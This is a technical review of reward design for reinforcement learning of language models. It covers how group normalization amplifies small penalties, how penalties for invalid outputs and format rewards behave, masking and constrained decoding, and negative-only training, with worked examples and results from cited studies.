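Group normalization instead magnifies a small penalty when the outputs are otherwise equal. Lin and colleagues consider a group of N right answers, one of which receives a small penalty ε, for example for an unnecessary zoom. The penalized answer's reward is ε(N − 1)/N below the mean, and each of the others is ε/N above it. The standard deviation is ε√(N − 1)/N. Dividing by it cancels ε, so the advantage is −√(N − 1) for the penalized answer and 1/√(N − 1) for each of the others.

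With 12 outputs, the costly answer gets −3.32 and the others get +0.30. A wrong answer in a group that is half right gets −1, so the update discourages a right answer with one extra zoom more than three times as strongly as that wrong answer. This is true whether the zoom costs 0.1 or 0.001. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by N − 1 instead of N and gives −3.18.)

The same penalty has little effect in a group with both right and wrong answers. If six of the 12 answers are right and one of these receives a penalty of 0.01, its advantage is 0.98 instead of 1.00. The gap between the penalized answer and the other right ones is 0.02, compared with 3.62 in the all-correct group.

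*The Overthinker's DIET* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this distortion for a length penalty. The variance of right-or-wrong scores is highest on problems the model solves about half the time, so normalization weakens the length penalty there. On problems it almost always or almost never solves, the penalty becomes stronger than intended. If the length penalty has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is unrelated to correctness, it counts about five times as much on a problem the model always solves as on one it solves half the time.

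Capping a small reward does not prevent this. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) adapted a model to 30 competition problems without reference answers. An output scored +1 if it agreed with the majority answer and −1 otherwise. Outputs in the majority could also gain or lose up to 0.05, depending on how the model's uncertainty varied through the text. When all outputs agreed, their rewards differed only by this adjustment, and Gwak and Ritter note that the coefficient they used to keep it small approximately cancelled out.

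The adjustment raised accuracy over four benchmarks by 2.08 percentage points compared with the same training without it, so an amplified tie-breaker can still be useful. When every answer in a group is correct, there is no difference in correctness to learn from anyway. But such groups become more common as the model improves, so small penalties account for a growing share of the updates.

### Groups in which every output is invalid

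When every output for a prompt is invalid, the scores are equal and produce no update, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. PPO can still discourage these outputs until its value function predicts the penalty for that prompt.

The chance of an all-invalid group depends heavily on the group's size. If 90% of outputs are invalid, 43% of groups of eight will be all-invalid, compared with 19% of groups of 16 and 0.1% of groups of 64. If 50% of outputs are invalid, only 0.4% of groups of eight will be all-invalid. These figures assume that every prompt has the same invalid rate. If a few prompts cause most of the failures, all-invalid groups are more common than the average rate suggests.

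Larger groups help only if the model sometimes writes a valid output. If it never does, the developers have to change the template or the parser, or show the model examples of the format before reinforcement learning starts. Removing prompts that never get a valid output saves computation but doesn't teach the model the format. Lin and colleagues removed single-image questions that their starting model answered correctly either zero times or at least seven times in eight attempts.

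### Normalizing each reward separately

Chen and colleagues fix the distortion by normalizing correctness and the penalty separately, then subtracting w times the normalized penalty from the normalized correctness, where w is a chosen weight. In the all-correct group of 12, the normalized correctness is zero for every answer, so the penalized answer gets an advantage of −3.32w. With a weight of 0.1 that is −0.33, which is small compared with the −1 for a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct.

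In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, normalizing each reward separately gave higher accuracy for a given response length than adding the rewards before normalizing, at every penalty setting tried. The full method, which also adjusts the penalty to each problem's difficulty, raised average accuracy from 48.6% to 50.2% and used 41% fewer tokens than the starting model. Without separate normalization, the full method performed so poorly that it was left out of the plot.

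Separate normalization also works for an invalidity penalty. In the eight-output group, a penalty weight of 1 gives right answers an advantage of +1.87, wrong answers −0.20 and invalid outputs −2.51. Before any further scaling, the gap between right and wrong answers is 2.07 at any penalty weight.

The designer gives up a fixed penalty ratio in return. If a share a of the outputs is right and a share i is invalid, the ratio that results is

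k = w · √(a(1 − a)) / √(i(1 − i))

With w at 1, this is 1.1 for the eight-output group, 4.0 for a group of 64 with 32 right answers and one invalid output, and 0.5 for a group of 16 with one right answer and eight invalid outputs. The penalty is relatively mild when the model often fails at both the task and the format, and it grows harsher as invalid outputs become rare. That may suit a task in which another program has to read every answer, but it is a poor fit if the designer chose k to reflect how much harm an unreadable answer does.

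*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recommends normalizing each reward separately for a different reason. Suppose an output can earn one point for correctness and one for format, and a group has two outputs. GRPO gives them the same advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though an output with 2 points meets one more requirement than an output with 1. With separate normalization, the advantages are twice as large when the totals are 0 and 2. *BalCapRL* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to image captions, proves more generally that adding rewards before normalizing discards information about which rewards made up each total.

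That is not a loss if the designer's true objective is the sum, because two outputs with the same total should then get the same advantage. *GDPO* also includes an example that doesn't work, in which three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1. Liu, Dong and colleagues expect normalizing the rewards separately to give these outputs non-zero advantages, but the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added.

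Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained models to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Each question had four outputs. These are the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a public benchmark, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
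| Separate normalization | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, separate normalization improved on GRPO by a smaller margin, 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. The method also rescales the advantages over the whole batch, so these gains do not come from separate normalization alone.

The third row shows a failure without the division. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute it to unstable training, but the sizes of the rewards could also explain it. The correctness reward could vary by 6 points and the format reward by only 1. When a group's outputs differ only in format, GRPO's division makes the 1-point difference count as much as a 6-point difference would. Without the division, its effect stays small, and groups with large differences in correctness can outweigh it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues,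 2025) drops the division because it amplifies noise in rewards that vary continuously. The paper avoids the problem of mismatched scales by multiplying its two rewards instead of adding them.

Even with separate normalization, the weights are not easy to set. In a second experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for right answers to maths problems and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

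Giving the length reward only to correct answers raised accuracy on AIME but also made more answers overlong. With separate normalization, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

### One scale for the whole batch

Lin and colleagues subtract a leave-one-out mean within each group but divide by a single number for the whole batch, the square root of the average squared advantage. This keeps all advantages in proportion, so a tiny penalty isn't amplified and stays tiny next to a wrong answer. A large penalty still dominates, because it stays large and also raises the common divisor, which shrinks the other advantages. In the earlier batch of two prompts, where one prompt has four right and four wrong answers, each of those right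 answers gets an advantage of about +1.02 when k is 0 but only +0.29 when k is 5.

Their ablations directly compare the two kinds of scaling, using the same 9-billion-parameter model, data and reward. Dividing by each group's standard deviation did better at all ten settings on their two benchmarks of small details in large photographs, but worse in 13 of 14 measurements on eight more general benchmarks. Correctness was the only reward, so the experiment had no small penalty to amplify. The results still give reason to doubt that either kind of scaling is better in general.

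*Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models* (2026) uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. The method first subtracts a baseline reward from each output's reward, which leaves values near zero for questions that the model can answer without using the order of events in a video. Group normalization would scale the small remaining differences up to the same scale as larger ones, while batch normalization keeps them small.

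Using the batch's mean also usually gives every output in an all-invalid group a negative advantage, because the group's scores are below that mean. This may help the model stop producing the same kind of invalid output, since lowering the probability of the outputs it wrote raises that of others. But the update contains no information about which of the others are valid. If every possible output for a prompt gets the same score, these updates average out to zero and only add noise.

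### A penalty computed from the valid outputs

Another option is to leave invalid outputs out of the normalization and choose their advantage afterwards. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains models to predict past events using only information from before a cutoff date. The model must give its evidence, reasoning and prediction in JSON, and an output is invalid if the parser can't read it.

One method normalizes the rewards of the valid outputs, then computes two candidate penalties: the lowest valid advantage minus 1, and −5 times the highest valid advantage. Invalid outputs get whichever is closer to zero, so the penalty never exceeds five times the highest valid advantage. Long invalid outputs get a reduced penalty because they often contain useful reasoning and break the format only at the end. If just one output is valid, it gets an advantage of 0 and the invalid ones get −1. If none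 is valid, the method skips the group.

In the eight-output group, with rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, this method gives right answers an advantage of +1 and wrong answers −1. The two candidates for an invalid output's advantage are −2 and −5, so each invalid output gets −2 before any reduction for length. Adding more invalid outputs would not change the advantages of the other six, so wrong answers would still have negative advantages.

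The cap matters when nearly all the valid outputs get the same reward. If ten of 12 outputs are right, one is wrong and one is invalid, each right answer gets an advantage of +0.32 and the wrong one gets −3.16. Without the cap, the invalid output would get −4.16, which is 13 times the size of a right answer's advantage. Zhang and Stadie saw ratios from 11:1 to 99:1 in an earlier version, and they argue that such a penalty makes the model learn mostly about the format.

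With the cap, the invalid output gets −1.58, half the penalty for the wrong answer. This favors invalid outputs when a valid answer would probably be wrong. If all valid outputs earn the same reward, their advantages are about zero, and so are the cap and the penalty. The rule can therefore almost stop penalizing invalid outputs on prompts where the model's valid outputs are always correct. The rule also has no fixed k, so the penalty does not correspond to any single reward table.

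The evidence for the cap comes from the project's history. In the first version, a single weak penalty covered malformed outputs, and the share of outputs that the parser could not read rose from 2% to over 90% by step 200. The second version had the uncapped penalty, and one run deteriorated from step 35 and stopped at step 63. After Zhang and Stadie added the cap, training no longer broke down in this way. But in the same revision they also reduced the penalty for long outputs, removed weights that had dampened the updates, lowered the sampling temperature and loosened the limit on probability increases. Their account shows that a penalty can fail by being too weak or too strong, but not how much the cap contributed to the recovery.

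## What happens when the penalty for invalid outputs is varied

### A sweep in a strategy game

One of the simplest experiments on the size of the penalty for invalid actions used a small strategy game instead of a language model. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents from scratch with PPO. Each agent controlled a base and a worker on a square map. It earned 1 point when the worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to the base. An episode lasted at most 200 steps.

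At each step the agent chose the map cell of the unit it wanted to command, one of six types of action, and details such as a direction. Many combinations were invalid, such as an order to an empty cell. Huang and Ontañón gave each invalid action a penalty of 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1. They also tried masking, which prevents the agent from choosing most invalid actions at all. These are the average points per episode at the end of training, over four runs:

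| Treatment of invalid actions | 4×4 map | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Penalty of −0.1 | 30 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of −0.01 | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0 | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Masking | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The order of the three milder settings on the smallest map may be due to chance, since an average of 30 could come from three runs that reached 40 and one that earned nothing. The failure at −1 is much clearer, because the 16 runs with that penalty earned almost nothing on any map.

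Most of those agents had still learned to avoid invalid actions. On the three smaller maps, they had completely stopped trying to command empty cells or units that weren't theirs. But they had also stopped harvesting, or had never started. Doing nothing is one of the six action types, so an agent can probably avoid every penalty by selecting its own worker and leaving it idle.

This happens because an untrained agent incurs penalties far more often than it harvests successfully. The largest map has 576 cells, and usually only two hold units that the agent can command. To harvest, it must pick the worker's cell, the harvest action and the right one of four directions. Even if the worker is next to a resource, a random choice succeeds once in 13,824 attempts, and more than 13,700 of the others incur a penalty. On the 4×4 map, it succeeds once in 384 attempts, and at least 336 of the others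 incur a penalty. The agent therefore learns to avoid penalties long before it learns to earn points. Once it rarely tries to harvest, it has little chance of discovering that harvesting earns points.

Removing the penalty did not solve the problem on larger maps. Without it, agents on the 10×10 map still tried to command something they didn't control in about 193 of the 200 steps. Agents in every setting earned their first point within 3.5% of the training time, but rewards were too rare to learn from.

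The total penalty over an episode also matters. An agent that makes an invalid choice at every step loses 200 points at a penalty of −1, but only 2 points at −0.01. A successful episode usually earns 40. With the smallest penalty, an agent can therefore make many mistakes and still learn to harvest, provided that the map is small enough for it to sometimes succeed by chance.

### Removing invalid choices instead of penalizing them

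A masked agent avoids most of this search. Its network scores each action, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Masking replaces an invalid action's score with a huge negative number, which makes its probability practically zero. If four actions each have a probability of 25% and one is invalid, masking raises the other three to about 33% each. Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting update is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy.

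The mask covered only the choice of units to command or attack, so an agent could pick a useless direction. Masked agents still earned their first point within 0.1% of the training time and reached 40 points on every map.

A mask leaves the agent with no reason to learn which choices are invalid. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average fell to 33.5 points on the smallest map and about 17 on the two largest. On the largest map, the agents made about 150 invalid choices per episode. On the three larger maps, they still did far better than agents trained with penalties.

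The update also has to use the masked probabilities. In a variant where the agent chose actions using the masked probabilities but the update used the original ones, the policy changed much more from one update to the next. On the largest map, these agents needed 49% of the training time to reach 40 points, compared with 18% for correct masking.

The equivalent for language models is grammar-constrained decoding. A grammar defines the permitted format, and at each step the software removes every token that would break it. The model can then write only text that fits the format, but it can still reach the length limit before finishing.

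In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested constrained decoding on models that write business process diagrams in JSON. The grammar guaranteed well-formed JSON with the expected main fields, but a diagram could still be invalid, for example if an arrow linked two participants in a way the notation forbids. Constrained decoding modestly increased the number of valid outputs from weaker models, but it had no clear effect on the best ones and did not fix poor diagrams.

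This test was much weaker than the one in the game because Rombach and colleagues applied the grammar only after training, so it could not help a model find good outputs while it was learning. A grammar would probably help most during the training of a model that almost never writes a valid output. The lesson about masked probabilities should apply in that case too.

### Business process diagrams with a penalty of −1 or 0

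In the same study, Rombach and colleagues mainly compared reward functions, including two that differ only in the invalidity penalty. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B to turn a written description of a business process into a diagram. An output was invalid if the software could not parse it or translate it into the standard notation, or if the diagram had fewer than two elements.

Each valid diagram received three scores between 0 and 1. The syntactic score measured how well the diagram followed 16 rules of the notation, such as having a start and an end. The pragmatic score used 15 measures of size and complexity, with simpler diagrams generally scoring higher. The semantic score measured similarity to a reference diagram. In the comparison of penalties, the reward for a valid diagram was the average of the three scores, and an invalid output received either −1 or 0.

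Training used GSPO with groups of four outputs. Like GRPO, GSPO normalizes rewards within each group, but it limits the change in probability of a whole output instead of each token.

The study covers 48 configurations: two models, two starting points, six reward functions, and decoding with or without the grammar. Since the grammar only acts after training, these come from 24 trained models. Only one of the six reward functions used a penalty of 0, so the direct comparison of penalties rests on four pairs of runs. Rombach and colleagues tested each model on 105 new descriptions, with one output for each. These are the results without the grammar:

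| Model and training | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned only | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, then penalty −1 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, then penalty 0 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 | 99 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned only | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned, then penalty −1 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
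| Qwen, fine-tuned, then penalty 0 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |
| Llama, no fine-tuning, penalty −1 | 0.664 | 0.885 | 0.546 | 88 |
| Llama, no fine-tuning, penalty 0 | 0.850 | 0.923 | 0.583 | 76 |
| Qwen, no fine-tuning, penalty −1 | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.601 | 94 |
| Qwen, no fine-tuning, penalty 0 | 0.784 | 0.935 | 0.598 | 97 |

The penalty did not significantly change any of the three scores for the fine-tuned Llama. Reinforcement learning raised the model's valid outputs from 36 to about 100 either way.

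A score of 0 was a severe enough penalty because valid diagrams averaged about 0.8, so an invalid output already scored far below the rest of its group. Suppose three valid diagrams score 0.75, 0.79 and 0.83, and the fourth output is invalid. After group normalization, the invalid output's advantage is −1.73 whether it scores 0 or −1. The larger penalty mainly shrinks the differences among the valid diagrams. The gap in advantage between the best and worst of them falls from 0.23 with a score of 0 to 0.10 with −1.

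Qwen's results did change with the penalty. When training started from the fine-tuned model, its syntactic score was 0.888 with the penalty and 0.750 without it, although the model trained without the penalty wrote slightly more valid diagrams. Without the penalty, its pragmatic score was higher and its semantic score was slightly lower. The differences in all three scores were statistically significant.

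### Convergence on a template

Without the penalty, the fine-tuned Qwen learned to draw nearly the same simple diagram for every description. The standard deviation of its syntactic score across descriptions was only 0.002. The diagram followed about 12 of the 16 rules of the notation and was so small that it got an almost perfect pragmatic score. Its semantic score was only 0.02 below that of the model trained with the penalty, so the semantic reward did little to discourage reusing one structure.

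Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty of −1 prevented this by keeping the model's diagrams varied. They argue that different processes need different diagrams, so a model that must produce valid outputs for all of them cannot rely on one template. But the template was valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions, while the more varied model produced valid outputs for 101. A stronger penalty for invalid outputs should therefore have increased the incentive to use the template.

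If invalid outputs count as −1, the model trained without the penalty averages 0.737 on the test descriptions and the model trained with it averages 0.724. If they count as 0, the first model averages 0.746 and the second 0.762. Each model therefore scores higher than the other under the reward function that the other was trained on. The differences are small, but they also suggest that the models differ because of the path that training took, not because each found the best behaviour for its own reward.

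The penalty did not reliably prevent convergence on narrow sets of diagrams either. It happened in two Llama runs with a penalty of −1, both with syntactic scores of about 0.66. One had started without fine-tuning, and the other gave the syntactic score three times the weight of each of the other scores. The run with equal weights had a syntactic score of 0.926.

Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Llama produced only 36 valid outputs, fewer than half as many as Qwen. This also casts doubt on Rombach and colleagues' argument that the penalty made no difference for Llama because fine-tuning had already made its invalid outputs rare. If a penalty matters most when a model often fails, it should have mattered more for Llama than for Qwen.

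Another possible explanation is that the larger penalty shrank the differences among Qwen's valid diagrams and so weakened the push towards the simplest ones. Given the fine-tuned Qwen's initial rate of valid outputs, about 70% of groups of four would contain at least one invalid output. But the same thing should have happened to Llama, so neither this explanation nor the previous one fits both models.

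### How much the four comparisons can support

Some of these differences could be due to chance, because each penalty-free setting had only one run. The equal-weight reward with a penalty of −1 had two runs from each starting point, which used separate implementations of the same formula. Without fine-tuning, Llama's two runs with this penalty produced 88 and 39 valid outputs, with syntactic scores of 0.664 and 0.839. The run without a penalty produced 76 valid outputs and scored 0.850. The figures in the table suggest that the penalty increases valid outputs and lowers syntactic quality, but the second run with the penalty produced fewer valid outputs than the run without one and had a similar syntactic score.

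The result for Qwen is more convincing because, from both starting points, runs with the penalty had higher syntactic scores, and the difference was larger than the difference between duplicate runs. The four equal-weight runs with the penalty, two from each starting point, scored between 0.875 and 0.895. The two without it scored 0.750 and 0.784.

The significance tests compare two trained models across many descriptions. They can show that those two models differ, but not whether the penalty caused the difference, because they don't measure how much the result would change if Rombach and colleagues trained the same model again. Even the two supposedly equivalent runs of the fine-tuned Llama differed significantly in syntax, with scores of 0.926 and 0.869.

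The quality scores leave out invalid outputs, so a model that fails on difficult descriptions can look better than one that draws something for them. If every invalid output is counted as 0 and the three scores are averaged over all 105 descriptions, the run with the penalty scores higher in all four pairs, but by no more than 0.03. On the same measure, the duplicate runs of Llama without fine-tuning differ by 0.29.

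Other choices had a much larger effect on validity than the penalty did. Among the ten Llama runs with a penalty of −1, the number of valid outputs ranged from 26 to 102. The fine-tuned Llama wrote 102 valid outputs when all the scores had equal weight, but only 38 when the semantic score had three times the weight of each of the others.

### Format rules for maths and question answering

Strict format rules are riskier in maths, where they can reject a correct answer over a missing box.

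In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained to follow instructions. Their usual reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, with no format reward. With this reward, Llama-3.1-8B's average score over six maths benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 40.3% to 55.2%.

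A later experiment used a stricter reward that gave −1 to any response that broke a format rule, such as the rule to put the final answer in a box. Llama's responses quickly grew longer, but its accuracy did not improve and training collapsed. Qwen followed the format from the start and did well at first, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

A small example shows how this rule can mislead a weak model. Suppose a group of eight outputs contains two correct answers without a box, one wrong answer in a box, and five wrong answers without one. If incorrect answers in the right format still score 0, group normalization gives these advantages:

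| Output | Reward for correctness only | −1 for broken format |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no box (two outputs) | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| Wrong, boxed (one output) | −0.58 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, no box (five outputs) | −0.58 | −0.38 |

Under the strict rule, the update encourages only a wrong answer and discourages the correct solutions as much as the other wrong ones. If the model later learns to use the box, correctness can affect the update again, but by then the model may have lost some of the reasoning that produced correct answers.

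The experiment does not show whether the size of the penalty caused the damage, because the strict rule both penalized invalid outputs and removed the reward for correct answers in the wrong format. Scoring outputs with a broken format 0 would have tested the effect of removing that reward alone.

Qwen's later decline needs a different explanation, because Qwen already used the format. Longer reasoning may sometimes have hit the length limit before reaching a boxed answer. Under the penalty ratio, that risk may have outweighed the benefit of reasoning for longer, so training favoured shorter reasoning. This would fit the shorter responses, but it is only a guess.

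### Cases where a format reward helps

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *SSRL* that a mild format reward improved results when they trained Llama models to answer factual questions by imitating a search engine. The model writes its reasoning, a search query, the information that a search might return, and an answer, all from memory and each between its own tags.

A correct answer scored 1 in the right format and 0.9 otherwise, while a wrong answer scored 0.1 in the right format and 0 otherwise. Even a correct answer with broken tags therefore scored well above any wrong answer. The penalty ratio was 0.11, the same as in the main scores of *Magistral*.

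Models trained with this format reward did better on all the benchmarks tested than models trained without it. Removing the reward also made responses much longer. Fan and colleagues suggest that the format helps because it leads the model to divide a question into searches.

Fan and colleagues also used the information tags to exclude the text between them from the training update, and found that this improved results. If a model trained without a format reward stopped using the tags properly, this exclusion could no longer work. Some of the format reward's benefit may therefore have come from keeping the exclusion in place.

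In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used format rewards to keep a model's responses varied. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems using 13 prompt templates. Some asked for free-form reasoning, some for reasoning between tags, and others for a separate check of the answer. Each template had its own format reward between 0 and 1, and correctness had a separate reward of 0 or 1.

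The format checks were lenient. They gave partial credit when only some of the required tags were present and ignored tag order, although a missing or duplicated tag earned nothing. Lu and colleagues found that these checks taught the formats without more complex pattern matching. This is evidence that simple rules can work, but it does not show that stricter rules would have done worse.

When Lu and colleagues removed the format rewards but kept the varied templates, accuracy was consistently lower and training collapsed after about 1,500 steps. The model mostly wrote free-form reasoning regardless of the template. With the format rewards, it was still improving after 2,000 steps and reached its best score on a benchmark of 500 maths problems, 80.4%, at step 2,480. Combining varied templates with format rewards delayed collapse, but Lu and colleagues warn that it can still occur after long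 enough training.

In this case, the format rewards mostly gave the model a reason to follow different instructions, which kept it from practising only one kind of response. Validity was probably not the main benefit, because both versions had to put the final answer in a box for the verifier to find it.

### A format reward that made no difference

Tan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Video-ToC*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos. They first fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples that showed the required format, then used GRPO with and without a format reward. The results were nearly identical:

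| Training | MMVU | MVBench | VideoMME | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without format reward | 66.1% | 65.0% | 58.6% | 100% |
| With format reward | 66.2% | 64.7% | 58.6% | 100% |

The first three columns show accuracy on video understanding benchmarks. Fine-tuning had already taught the model the format well, so nearly every output would have earned the same format reward, and a reward shared by all outputs doesn't affect the advantages.

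Even the run without a format reward gave the model a reason to follow the format. Tan and colleagues note that the verifier could miss a correct answer outside the required tags, which might then receive no reward. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a format reward to a rule that already discouraged invalid outputs.

### Whether initial validity explains the disagreement

One explanation for these conflicting results is that they depend on how often the model follows the format before reinforcement learning. A strict rule would harm models that rarely follow it, because most of their correct answers would lose their reward. It would make little difference to models that almost always do. Five of the cases give some indication of initial validity:

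| Model | Valid at the start | Change to the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base (Zeng and colleagues) | Low | −1 for a broken format | Collapse |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base (Zeng and colleagues) | High | −1 for a broken format | Decline later in training |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned (Rombach and colleagues) | 34% | −1 instead of 0 | No significant effect on quality |
| Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned (Rombach and colleagues) | 74% | −1 instead of 0 | Better syntax, more varied diagrams |
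| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned (Tan and colleagues) | High | Added format reward | No difference |

The collapse of the base Llama and the lack of effect in the video study fit this explanation, but the other three cases do not. Zeng and colleagues' Qwen followed the format at first but still got worse, and in the process-modelling study the penalty mattered for the model whose outputs were valid more often. Initial validity can therefore be at most part of the explanation.

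The score given to a correct answer in the wrong format seems to matter at least as much. Under the strict maths rule, such an answer scored less than a wrong answer in the right format, but under Fan and colleagues' reward it scored nine times as much. This problem does not arise in the process-modelling study, because a diagram that the software cannot read has no quality score.

The reward used by Lu and colleagues suggests that even a large format reward can be harmless if correctness is still rewarded separately. If they added the two parts, perfect formatting earned as much as a correct answer. But a correct answer always scored more than a wrong one with the same formatting, so the model could learn to answer correctly before it had mastered the format.

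This comparison still involves different models and tasks. A more direct test would be to train one base model with several penalty sizes, each with and without a reward for correct answers in the wrong format. That would separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of rejecting correct answers because of their format.

### What a format reward can achieve alone

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes maths training in which the reward depended only on a response's format. Accuracy at first rose about as much as it did with a reward for correctness, but then stalled. Adding a reward based on length brought the results close to those from rewarding correctness.

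The early rise is possible because measured accuracy goes up when the verifier can parse more of the model's answers, even if the model is no better at maths.

The rise stops once every output has the right format and earns the same reward. At that point, a reward for correctness can still separate right answers from wrong ones. Training a second copy of a model with only a format reward is a useful control because it shows how much of an accuracy gain could have come from formatting alone.

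## Penalizing wrong answers, and right answers marked wrong

Once nearly all of a model's outputs are in a form the verifier can read, most penalties are for wrong answers. Scoring a wrong answer −1 instead of 0 makes no difference under group normalization, but designers can still weight the updates from right and wrong answers differently, or leave one kind out. They also have to account for verifiers that sometimes mark right answers wrong.

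### What a negative update does to the probabilities

A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If the model sampled token y and the output's advantage is A, the update changes the logits in proportion to

A · (1 − π(y)) for the sampled token

−A · π(v) for every other token v

where π is the current probability. A negative advantage lowers the logit of the sampled token and raises all the others, each in proportion to the probability it already had. A positive advantage does the reverse.

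Suppose a model has written "7 × 6 =" and is choosing among four tokens. The table shows each token's probability before and after one update, with a much larger step than in real training.

| Next token | Before | After a penalty on "48" | After a penalty on "52" | After a reward for "42" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (right) | 25% | 36% | 21% | 53% |
| 48 | 60% | 45% | 71% | 33% |
| 44 | 10% | 12% | 7% | 9% |
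| 52 | 5% | 6% | 1% | 5% |

The penalty on "48" frees 15 percentage points of probability, and 11 of them go to "42", the most likely alternative. The penalty on the rare "52" mostly raises the probability of "48", which is also wrong, and makes the right answer less likely. A negative update doesn't indicate which alternative is right, so its effect depends on which answers the model already assigns high probability.

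Rewarding "42" makes every other answer less likely. This is harmless here, but when a problem has several good solutions, rewarding one makes the other good ones less likely.

A wrong solution also contains much ordinary language, and the factor 1 − π(y) protects most of it. If the model gives a comma a probability of 99%, a penalty pushes its logit down by 0.01 units, compared with 0.40 for "48". *Unlikelihood training*, an older way to suppress unwanted text, lacks this protection. It minimizes −log(1 − π(y)), which pushes the logit down by π(y), or 0.99 units for the comma. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that this loss explodes on confident, trivial tokens such as punctuation and can destroy a model's reasoning.

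### Training on only right or only wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained some models only on right answers, with a reward of +1, and others only on wrong answers, with a reward of −1. They turned normalization off in both cases, because it would have turned the identical rewards into advantages of zero.

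The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with eight outputs per problem. For comparison, they also ran PPO and GRPO, which use both right and wrong answers.

They then measured accuracy over different numbers of attempts. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@256 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. If c of N samples are right, the estimated chance of at least one success in m attempts is

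1 − C(N − c, m) / C(N, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one right answer in four samples, the chance for two attempts is 1 − 3/6 = 50%. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
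| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Negative-only training never reinforced a right answer, yet it scored within a point of GRPO and PPO on MATH with one attempt per problem. Positive-only training did nearly as well with one attempt, but it scored below the untrained model with four (81.6% against 83.7%) and almost 6 points below it with 256. The differences on AIME 2025 are less reliable because the benchmark has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

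Qwen3-4B can reason at length in a "thinking mode", in which it scores 94.5% on MATH with one attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode off to see whether training could bring out an ability the model already had. Negative-only training reached 94.0% and GRPO 93.9%, while positive-only training did not improve the score.

The researchers also tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy stayed near its starting level in negative-only training, dropped quickly in positive-only training, and fell more gradually with PPO and GRPO. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also traces the loss of entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages.

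### Why the two halves differ

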